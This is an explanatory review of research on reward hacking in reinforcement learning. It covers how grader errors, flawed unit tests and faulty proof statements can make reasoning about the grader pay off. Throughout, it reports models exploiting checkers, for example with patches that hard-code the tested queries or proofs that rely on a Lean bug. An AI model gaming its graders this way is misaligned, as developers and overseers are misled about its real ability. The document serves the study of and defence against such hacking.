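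Selective use also makes the reward gap harder to measure. Suppose a model reasons about graders only on hard tasks, where this raises its reward from 0.10 to 0.30, and earns 0.90 on easy tasks without it. Across all tasks, attempts with grader-directed reasoning would look much worse than the rest, even though the reasoning helps wherever the model uses it. GRPO avoids this mistake by comparing attempts at the same task, and any estimate of the reward gap has to do the same.

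### Tasks too hard to solve honestly

On hard tasks, a model can gain more by exploiting a flaw, and it has less honest success to lose. Suppose exploiting a flaw always earns 1, so $g$ is 1 minus the honest success rate. In the first example, accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.55, a loss of one twelfth. On harder tasks, the loss could stay at 0.05 or shrink with the success rate.

| Honest success rate | Gain $g$ | Flawed tasks needed if $c$ = 0.05 | Flawed tasks needed if $c$ is a twelfth of the success rate |
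|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 100% | Never pays |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 5.3% | 0.4% |

If the task is impossible to solve honestly, exploiting the grader doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, so any flaw it can use increases its reward. GRPO strengthens this effect by giving rare successes a larger advantage.

Wrongful rejection may also be more common on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. If a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers those rejections, doing so would increase its reward far more on the hard problems.

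In most experiments on reward hacking, models hack more when tasks are harder. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted a hidden answer file and a bug in the source code of three games: Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. They tested five models at five levels of difficulty, and for most models and games the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 12 models. Hacking was low on tasks of one or two linked steps and rose sharply at five, though longer tasks may also offer more opportunities to cheat. Both studies tested models after training, so they show when trained models hack but not which behavior training rewards.

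In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. Hacking took over earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orderings. One explanation they suggest is that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where correct attempts are rare and offer little competition to hacks.

Harder tasks can also be harder to hack. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to hack during training did so less often on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval set, which the paper links to hacks being harder to carry out on LeetCode. If the honest success rate is 0.20 and an attempted exploit works only 30% of the time, the gain is 0.10 instead of 0.80. With a loss of one twelfth of the success rate, the threshold then rises from 2.1% to about 17%. The table therefore describes the most favourable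 case for hacking, in which flaws are as easy to exploit on hard tasks as on easy ones.

### Penalties on long reasoning

Some developers subtract reward for long responses. If the penalty is 0.01 per thousand tokens and grader-directed reasoning adds 3,000 tokens to every attempt, $c$ rises from 0.05 to 0.08. With $g$ at 0.40, the share of tasks that must be flawed for grader-directed reasoning to earn more reward rises from 12.5% to 20%.

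The same length penalty can favour hacking once the model has found a flaw, because a shortcut is often shorter than an honest solution. For example, a lookup table for three test cases takes little thought. If exploiting a flaw saves 20,000 tokens of difficult work, $g$ rises to 0.60 and the threshold falls back to about 13%. The penalty is most likely to discourage grader-directed reasoning on short, easy tasks, where there is little honest work to skip.

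*Physics of RL*, an essay that models how reward-seeking might emerge, treats training as always favouring reward-seeking if the model is intelligent enough and can infer what earns reward. The essay explicitly leaves out penalties on the length of reasoning. A commenter objected that it should account for the effort of thinking about reward, since a model that already does well on each task may gain too little from such thinking to justify the effort.

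Some models have reasoned at length about reward. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, researchers gave a late-training version of o3 a hint about what would earn reward, written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. The model decoded the hint entirely in its reasoning and then followed it. It would probably not have kept this habit if training had strongly discouraged long reasoning, although the test itself took place outside training.

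Grader-directed reasoning doesn't always make responses longer, either. In one test scenario that Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied, metagaming became steadily more common during training while the reasoning stayed about the same length. If thoughts about oversight replace other thoughts, a length penalty doesn't affect them, and they lower the reward only if they make the work on the task worse.

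### What nobody has measured in a frontier run

No published study of a frontier training run reports $a$, $f$ and $n$ separately for attempts with and without grader-directed reasoning. None reports the cost $c$, the gain $g$ or the share $\varphi$ of tasks with flaws that the model could use at a given stage of training. Audits like Rajan's estimate something close to $\varphi$ for public tasks, but frontier developers train on private ones.

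Anthropic has come closest to measuring the benefit of thinking about the grader. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being graded in high-risk coding environments, the part of the reward that depends on the model's behaviour fell. This suggests that the representations raised the reward there, but it doesn't show whether they did so by getting bad work accepted, avoiding wrongful rejection or improving the work.

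*Physics of RL* proposes starting with small models. Researchers would build tasks on which reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, train the model to reason that way often enough for reinforcement learning to act on it, and check whether a larger advantage makes the reasoning spread faster. They could then look in frontier runs for the quantities that mattered in the small models.

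## How does training turn a reward gap into a habit of reasoning?

A positive reward gap means that attempts with grader-directed reasoning currently earn more reward than other attempts, but the reasoning may still not become a habit. If a model almost never reasons about its grader, training has little to reinforce, and the gap may close before the reasoning has spread.

### Two growth curves for the same gap

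Let $p$ be the share of attempts that use grader-directed reasoning and $D$ the reward gap, which we hold fixed for now. The average reward is then $R_T + pD$, so attempts that use grader-directed reasoning earn $(1-p)D$ more than average.

Biologists use the *replicator equation* for a type that spreads in proportion to its current share and its advantage over the average. Here it becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)D.$$

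The *log-odds* of $p$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, therefore rise at the constant rate $D$. A share of 0.001 has log-odds of about −6.9 and a share of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so rising from the first to the second takes about $6.9/D$ units of time, or 138 units when $D = 0.05$.

A neural network doesn't adjust $p$ directly, but adjusts parameters that determine $p$. In the simplest case there is one such parameter, $z$, and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve known as a sigmoid. The plain *policy gradient* moves $z$ in the direction that increases average reward, at a speed proportional to the slope:

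$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)D.$$

Since $z$ is itself the log-odds of $p$, the log-odds now rise at $D$ times $p(1-p)$, a factor of only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001. Rarity slows the climb twice, because the model seldom samples the reasoning and because a small change in $z$ barely moves a small $p$. The climb to one half takes

$$\frac{1}{D}\int_{0.001}^{0.5}\frac{dp}{p^2(1-p)^2} \approx \frac{1{,}013}{D}.$$

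| Starting share | Time to reach 0.5, replicator form | Time to reach 0.5, plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2/D | 13/D |
| 0.01 | 4.6/D | 108/D |
| 0.001 | 6.9/D | 1,013/D |
| 0.0001 | 9.2/D | 10,017/D |

The length of a time unit depends on the learning rate, so the table doesn't give the number of training steps. Making the reasoning ten times rarer at the start adds 2.3/D to the replicator time, but it multiplies the plain-gradient time by nearly ten if the reasoning is already rare.

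Rad and colleagues derive both forms. In their analysis, GRPO without a penalty on how far each update moves the model's probabilities has the squared factor $[p(1-p)]^2$ in its equation for $p$, as the plain gradient does. Adding that penalty gives the replicator form. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain gradient, as does *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the alignment research group Geodesic. *Physics of RL* also uses sigmoids, although it describes its equations as looking "sort of" like classic replicator dynamics.

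GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which speeds up the climb. If attempts earn 0.6 on average, that standard deviation is about 0.49, so 1,013/D falls to roughly 500/D. On tasks where attempts earn only 0.05 on average, the division makes the climb more than four times as fast.

### Chance and the starting share

Both curves show averages over infinitely many samples, while a real training step uses a few hundred attempts. With 512 attempts per step, as in R1's training, and a starting share of 0.001, only about 40% of steps would contain any reasoning about the grader. If the first few examples happen to fail, training makes that reasoning even rarer. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population.

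Geodesic simulates a model that can fail a task, which earns 0, attempt it faithfully, which earns 0.8 on average, or hack it, which always earns 1. If hacking starts out rare, the model first learns to work faithfully, because it samples faithful attempts more often, and hacking takes over later. Once nearly all attempts are faithful, the remaining reward gap is between 0.8 and 1, and a hack with a share of 0.001 would need about 5,100 time units to reach one half. A training run might stop well before then. But when Geodesic simulated small samples, some runs sampled the hack early and settled on it, even from starting points where the average curve stays with faithful work until the run ends.

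This kind of selection also happens in language models, at least when experimenters train the alternatives into the model first. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer as either of two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model chose each name about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

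The same pattern appeared in a variant where one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. A reward that depends only on answers can therefore change how a model reasons. But these alternatives started out about equally common, and refusing earned nothing, so the reward gap was very large. In a new model, reasoning about the grader would probably start out much rarer and have a smaller advantage.

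### Random errors scale the gap

The source of the reward gap depends on the kind of mistake the grader makes. Random errors have no trigger, so their rates stay constant during training, but the rates of systematic errors can change because the model can learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers them.

For random errors, the break-even calculation gives a reward gap equal to the difference in accuracy multiplied by

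$$J = (1-n) - f,$$

the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Suppose grader-directed reasoning lowers accuracy by 0.05. A perfect grader gives it a gap of −0.05, and in the replicator form its share falls from 0.5 to 0.001 in 138 time units. A grader with a $J$ of 0.7 gives it a gap of −0.035, and the same fall takes 197 units. The errors delay the decline without reversing it.

Rad and colleagues predict that accuracy will rise when $J$ is positive, drift when it is zero and collapse when it is negative. In their Python experiment with randomly flipped rewards, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 problems. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

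| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The outcome clearly changes at zero. Their theory also predicts that every run with a positive $J$ would eventually reach the same accuracy, a result they call "rate, not fate". The experiment can't confirm this, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the runs' accuracies were still far apart. The two runs at 0.3 also differ, so $J$ doesn't capture everything even when errors are random.

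Other experiments limit the rule further. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a Qwen model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, close to the 76% it scored without flips. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although $J$ is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

When a grader's errors are systematic, $J$ measured before training can be badly misleading. If a grader accepts any answer containing a certain word, and 1% of wrong answers contain it, $J$ starts at 0.99. If the model learns to use the word every time, the grader accepts every answer and $J$ falls to 0.

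### Planted errors with very different effects

Some graders in the decimal arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues had this sort of flaw. An exact checker recorded true accuracy alongside the flawed reward. The table gives results for a Qwen model that started at 20.6%.

| Error in the grader | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
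| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

The random error affected half of all wrong answers from the first step but lowered final accuracy by only about three points. The word "python", though rare at first, ruined the model.

The two words had different effects because the model learned the behaviour that tended to come with each word, rather than simply inserting the word into its usual answers. "Certainly" came with an ordinary worked solution, so the model kept doing mostly correct arithmetic. Its accuracy stopped improving because nearly every attempt then earned full reward, leaving no differences for training to act on. "Python" came with code and invented results instead of arithmetic.

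To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*.$$

$S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that output $i$ would have received from a perfect grader. Suppose two of four attempts are correct, so correct attempts have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in both correct attempts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is 1/3. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average before the flawed grader rewards anything.

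They then trained a model on each of 51 three-word triggers, all of which appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's outputs. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

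"Reason step by" and "to the result" were about equally common, so they would have seemed about equally dangerous from a count of the grader's errors. But outputs containing "reason step by" were worse than average, and the model trained on it ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was less than half as common, and correct arithmetic displaced it before the habit could grow. "Add the first" was even rarer, but it spread because it accompanied correct solutions.

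Gupta and Joshi summarize the result as a loss of accuracy that follows conditional advantage times initial frequency. This product reflects both whether the rewarded behaviour damages the work and whether the model produces it often enough to reinforce it, which the overall error rate leaves out or mixes together. The product is still a rough guide. "Let me verify" has a negative product but ended with the highest accuracy of the four, so a harmful trigger may do no damage if it is rare. Egashira and colleagues themselves treat the two factors separately.

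Gupta and Joshi also say the "python" trigger that worked only half the time was harmless because its conditional advantage was low. That can't be right under the definition above, which uses a perfect grader's scores and so doesn't depend on how often the flawed grader responds to the trigger. A more likely explanation is that the trigger earned less reward.

Two further experiments show why a grader's error count is a poor guide to its effect on training. The researchers changed the grader that accepts near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. It then made fewer errors, but training went worse, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate. When they started from a model already tuned to follow instructions, the "python" error had no effect because that model never wrote the word.

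The same distinction applies to reasoning. The reward gap has two parts:

$$D = (a_G - a_T) + (E_G - E_T),$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of each style and $E$ is the reward that grader errors add to it on balance. The difference in accuracy plays the role of conditional advantage. If thinking about the grader makes the work worse but errors more than make up for it, training strengthens the reasoning and accuracy falls. If it makes the work better, training can strengthen it with no harm to accuracy. The arithmetic experiments show only how the outputs changed, which simple reflexes could explain.

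### When exploitation feeds itself

Gupta and Joshi note that the theory of random errors has no counterpart for errors that a model can exploit. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, supply part of one. They consider a grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and ask when the wrong ones make up a growing share, $q$, of the accepted answers. In simplified notation, the log-odds of $q$ change at the rate

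$$P(1-P)\,(L + qB),$$

where $P$ is the share of all answers that the grader accepts. $B$ is never negative, and it is larger when the parameter changes that favour hacks differ more from those that favour correct answers. $L$, which they call leakage, is positive when learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also helps hacks more than correct answers.

When hacks are very rare, $qB$ is close to zero, so whether they spread depends on $L$. If $L$ is −0.1 and $B$ is 1, hacks become rarer while they make up less than 10% of accepted answers and more common above that. This fits what happened to the rare trigger "let me verify", and it means a chance run of early hacks could push a model over the threshold. Moya and colleagues stress that the condition holds only at a given moment, since $L$ and $B$ change as the model learns. They did observe a language model's reward rise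 while its correctness fell.

### Why a gap can close without creating a habit

So far we have treated the gap as fixed, but task-directed reasoning usually improves during training, which can change the gap substantially. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result about training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum, training makes accepted responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities of accepted responses to the same prompt.

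Suppose grader-directed reasoning starts at a share of 0.001 and earns 0.80, while task-directed reasoning earns 0.60. Among accepted responses, the share with grader-directed reasoning is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.80}{0.001 \times 0.80 + 0.999 \times 0.60} \approx 0.0013.$$

If training removes every rejected response and changes nothing else, the share of responses that reason about the grader rises from 0.1% to 0.13% and then stops, because both styles now always earn full reward. Under the replicator equation with a fixed gap of 0.20, the share would reach one half in about 35 time units. The results differ because neither style can improve in the replicator equation, whereas here training corrects each response separately.

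Real models fall somewhere in between, because they use the same parameters for every prompt. Li and colleagues studied the effect of this sharing in a tiny network trained on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They kept that error rate fixed and varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

At the start, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared one, it ended at 16% on average, although individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The difference was much larger with GRPO, and the wrong answer shared by all problems came to dominate. When every problem had its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on how many problems shared the answer.

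An update on one problem also affects how the model answers others. Each time the grader accepts a wrong answer, the model becomes more likely to give it on other problems, and each time the grader rejects it, less likely. The net effect depends on how often the model gives that answer on each kind of problem. Whether the share of these wrong answers ended above its starting level also depended on the learning rate.

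A question such as "What do the tests check?" can come up in almost any programming task, so it resembles the shared answer more than the private ones. Training on tasks where asking it raises reward would make it more common across all tasks, and training on tasks where it wastes effort would make it less common. This is an extrapolation from a network with about 100,000 parameters that does no reasoning, and Li and colleagues caution that their shared error is a single identical string.

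### How many environments does reward-seeking need?

*Physics of RL* combines improvement and sharing in one model of reward-seeking. An *environment* is a kind of training task with its own grader. In each environment, the AI being trained has a *reward-seeking skill*, its average reward when it reasons about reward, and a *local skill*, its average reward when it doesn't. The difference between them is the reward gap at that point in training.

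Each skill improves with practice, which it gets in proportion to how often the model reasons that way. A skill's *learnability* is how quickly it improves with practice. At the start, the local skill gets nearly all the practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can still win in two ways. It can start at a higher skill level and spread before the local skill catches up, or it can start with no advantage but improve so fast that it overtakes the local skill despite getting less practice.

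Adding environments changes the contest through *transfer*. A model that reasons about reward more often in one environment becomes somewhat more likely to do so in others, and both skills can transfer too. When the environments are identical, the equations are the same as those for one environment with higher learnabilities. Adding environments then favours whichever side transfers better, and a general habit of asking what earns reward may transfer better than narrow tricks.

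A simplified calculation shows how this produces a threshold. Let the gap in each environment start at 0.20 and shrink at a rate of 0.1 as the local skill improves, with no transfer of local skill. Over a long run, one environment supplies a total push of 0.20/0.1 = 2. In the replicator form, reward-seeking needs 6.9 to climb from 0.001 to one half, so a single environment isn't enough. If each environment also passes on 5% of its push to every other, the total push in each of $N$ environments is

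$$2\,[1 + 0.05(N-1)],$$

which exceeds 6.9 when $N$ reaches 51. *Physics of RL* calls this threshold the *critical diversity*. The plain policy gradient needs a total push of about 1,013, so its threshold is far higher.

| Starting share of reward-seeking | Environments needed, replicator form | Environments needed, plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27 | about 1,060 |
| 0.001 | 51 | about 10,100 |
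| 0.0001 | 74 | about 100,000 |

These numbers come from invented inputs and simple equations, so they illustrate a pattern but don't estimate how many environments a real developer would need. Under the plain gradient, a tenfold drop in the starting share raises the threshold about tenfold, so the plot is nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Physics of RL* reports a roughly straight line from its own, fuller simulations.

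The pattern was similar when environments differed in their starting skills and learnabilities, with more transfer between similar environments. This held only when reward-seeking had a higher skill on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills. If thinking about reward usually lowers the score, training on more environments could make that thinking disappear faster.

The model makes several other simplifying assumptions:

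- Every attempt either is reward-seeking or isn't, and a single number in each environment controls how often it is.
- Both kinds of reasoning can eventually earn full reward.
- Improving at one skill does nothing for the other.
- Transfers from different environments simply add up.
- Training covers all environments at once instead of moving from easy to hard.

*Physics of RL* says that separating the two skills is probably unrealistic. A model that has worked out what the tests cover still has to write a program, so practice at programming should help both kinds of attempt. The post notes that reward-seeking would win more easily if local skill also raised reward-seeking skill. The commenter who wanted the post's model to include the effort of thinking about reward drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that reward-seeking may not be worth the effort if it mostly borrows local skill. The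 same commenter pointed out that effort could also favor reward-seeking, since one general skill may be easier to maintain than a separate one for every environment.

Both points seem right. When the two styles share the same programming ability, the gap shrinks to what knowledge of the grader adds, minus the effort of using it. Blind spots then matter more than in the original model, where reward-seeking can win just by improving faster.

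Other commenters question whether reward-seeking is special in the ways the model assumes. Arithmetic also transfers between environments, so being widely useful doesn't distinguish thinking about reward from ordinary competence. Another commenter thought that explicit reasoning about reward might help a model discover good strategies and carry lessons between tasks, but found it quite plausible that narrower motives would make the best strategies easier to notice and learn. If so, the local skill would be easier to learn than reasoning about reward.

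In another exchange, the post's author said the intended contrast was between acting in ways that earn high reward and thinking about the grading process in order to earn it, so the post's model covers reward-seekers that behave well as well as those that cheat. A commenter objected that this contrast merges the question of whether an AI plans ahead with the question of whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence. An AI could plan elaborately to satisfy a flawed measure of health without considering how its reward is computed.

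The evidence for critical diversity comes entirely from simulations. *Physics of RL* proposes, as future work, small-model experiments that would also vary the number of environments, to check whether reward-seeking wins from a lower starting share when there are more environments. Barzdukas and colleagues have shown that reward can select between ways of reasoning already present in a language model, and Li and colleagues have shown that shared parameters can spread an error from prompt to prompt in a tiny language model. Neither group tested whether more varied training makes a model reason more about its grader.

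## What do unit tests and answer checkers miss?

Answer checkers usually err by rejecting correct answers written in a form their rules don't cover, while unit tests usually err by accepting programs that fail on untested inputs. A model can gain reward by learning to present its answers in a form the checker accepts, or by writing code that passes the tests without doing everything the task asks.

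### Correct answers in an unexpected form

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives examples of correct answers that checkers can reject, such as "0.5π", which has several equivalent forms, and "3 hours", which a model might express in other units. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of that paper's measurements, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of all correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers.

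The survey also cites *TinyV* (2025), which examined about 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The checker had rejected these mostly because the response or the reference contained ordinary words. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, which is easy to confuse with the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that were rejected. Suppose a checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and rejects 400. If 38.5% of those 400 are also correct, it has rejected 154 of 754 correct answers, a false-negative rate of about 20%.

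Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured wrongful rejection without asking anyone to judge the answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop, so any rejection of a rewrite must be a mistake. Xin ran four widely used checkers on the rewrites and scored each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle.

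| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer from DeepSeek's mathematics work | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Cascade of text, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Crashes before a verdict |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The last two rows are settings of the same software library, and they gave different results for about half of the rewrites. In the default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Xin had invented 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare notation, and without them the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%. Neither range gives the error rate in a training run, because models don't produce all these rewrites equally often.

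Xin also found that the cascade produces false positives because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. A model could exploit this by approximating large numbers instead of calculating them exactly, but its approximations would have to be within 0.01%.

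When a checker wrongly rejects correct answers, a model usually gains little by continuing to reason about the checker. Once it has learned to leave off a full stop that the checker rejects, it can do so on every question without further thought. Gupta and Joshi cite models that learned to put their answers inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command so that Math-Verify would accept them. Reasoning about the checker could remain useful where the expected form changes between questions, for example when a reference answer might be in minutes or hours.

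### Programs that pass too few tests

*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two weaknesses in test suites. Some tests never run part of the code that a patch changes. Others run the code but check its behaviour too superficially to detect errors.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a case from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports with tests from the same projects. The task required a curve-fitting function, `PolyFit`, to handle missing values. The tests covered only data in which both x and y had missing values, and an incorrect patch passed them.

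Estimates of how often wrong patches pass the tests vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports two earlier audits of SWE-bench patches. The first checked 251 patches from one system by hand and found that 12.75% were wrong but passed. The second covered three systems on the cleaned-up SWE-bench Verified and found that an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *SWE-ABS* added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, and these rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026).

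*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gives a low estimate of how many passing patches are wrong. Of 216 patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, only four were rejected by LeetCode, a programming site with much larger hidden test suites. The paper suggests the number is low because debugging tasks start from a nearly correct program, which leaves less room for undetected mistakes.

These studies count wrong patches. Rajan instead used an attacker to measure how many tasks would accept at least one wrong patch. Gupta and Joshi report Rajan's original result, 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks (14 of 49). Rajan later found that the attacker's passing patches on three of those tasks were correct fixes, which lowered the rate to 22.4%. Counting only patches that fail on inputs mentioned in the bug report would lower it to 8.2%.

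The survey's figure for R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, is at least 25%. It comes from 4 of 16 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly range from about 10% to 50%. Rajan could not recheck these results by running the patches because the original audit had not saved them.

Some of the successful attacks in Rajan's newer audits closely resemble the lookup table in the sorting example. On SWE-bench Pro V2, one patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two dangerous arguments used in the tests.

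### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers stop using SWE-bench Verified, its own benchmark of 500 coding tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions during training, and many tests rejected correct solutions.

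For the second finding, OpenAI chose 138 tasks on which models gave inconsistent results, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI, at least 59.4% of these tasks had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. The rate among the other 362 tasks is probably lower, because OpenAI selected tasks that gave models trouble.

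*Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes faulty tests that required a particular implementation or checked for features the bug report never mentioned. Even if a model already has a working fix, it can benefit from considering what such hidden tests expect. If the tests call a function by a name that appears nowhere in the task, the model has to guess that name to earn the reward, however well it programs.

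Training environments have the same problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used two families of language models to check whether each test in SWE-Gym, another training collection, required something that neither the task nor the existing code determined. The cleaned-up version has 1,087 tasks, 184 of them with repaired descriptions.

Tests written by language models can be much worse. Rajan asked a model to write extra tests that would reject the audit's wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct fix. One required `escape()` to decode HTML symbols, when its purpose is to encode them. A test like that in the grader would stop any honest attempt from earning reward. Running each new test on the correct fix catches this particular fault.

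### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even formal proof checkers can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. In Lean, a widely used system, a proof is a piece of code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that the kernel only certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person or a language model has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation is faithful.

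Small errors in translating a problem into Lean can change its meaning. In Lean's natural-number arithmetic, 2 − 3 and division by zero both give 0. A translator can also leave out a condition or write conditions that contradict each other. Anything follows from contradictory conditions, so the proof becomes trivial. In one case, an AI system called Aristotle solved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős in a weaker form than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the system found an easy proof.

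Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 statements from 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 faults that the software could prove. Many of the versions overlap, and half of the proven faults came from one benchmark whose files assumed statements without proof, so these counts don't give a general error rate.

Faulty statements can lower scores as well as raise them. Neither of two AI provers solved any of 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. After researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

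When the statement a model has to prove is too weak, the model can earn easy reward by reasoning only about the task, since the statement is the task it was given. Reasoning about the grader becomes useful when the checking software is faulty. Before a fix in Lean 4.20, for example, a command could report success without giving the kernel a complete proof to check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this bug.

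### What an attacker finds and what a model in training finds

Rajan's attacker is a language model told to write wrong patches that pass. It broke 57.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks when it was shown 30 lines of the correct fix, and 32.0% without them. A model in training is told to fix the bug, and often it can't see the tests. A correct fix also earns it the same reward, so on tasks it can already solve, a wrong fix earns nothing extra. The share of tasks that an attacker can break is therefore an upper bound on the share that an equally capable model would learn to exploit.

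Rajan also looked for wrong fixes in attempts by models that had no instructions to cheat.

| What Rajan counted | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks that an attacker could break | 100 tasks | 23% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 tasks that an attacker could break | 112 tasks | 8.0% |
| Wrong fixes in SWE-smith, a public set of training data | 5,016 attempts | 6.5% |
| Wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces, another public set | 384 attempts | 2.3% |
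| Wrong fixes among leading models' passing patches on DeepSWE 1.1 | 1,344 patches | 0.9% |

The first two rows are shares of tasks and the others are shares of attempts, which partly explains the gap between them, because a task can have a large flaw that models rarely hit. The lower figures may also leave out many wrong fixes. Rajan counted a patch as wrong on DeepSWE only after a series of strict checks, while another audit, TestJack, used different models and a different rule and rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on that benchmark.

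The upper bound holds only for a given level of attacker skill and effort, since the figure rose from 22.4% to 57.8% with a stronger attacker. A training run can also make far more attempts than Rajan's attacker did, and it reinforces any that succeed. An audit with an older model may therefore underestimate what a newer one could find during training.

### Training on leaky tests

In the original paper, Rajan called for an experiment comparing models trained on flawed tests with models trained on repaired ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports such an experiment. It used 250 short Python problems from MBPP, a public set with about three tests per problem. Before training, 15.3% of the sampled programs that passed these tests failed a larger set with about a hundred tests per problem.

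The experiment trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on the original tests and, separately, on the larger set. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, with everything else the same. Training on the original tests produced 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new problems, always graded with the larger set, both versions improved slightly and finished 0.20 points apart, with a likely maximum difference of 0.75. The weak original tests inflated the training score but had little or no effect on the model's ability.

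An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set found that about 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of invalid inputs, time limits or mistakes in the extra tests.

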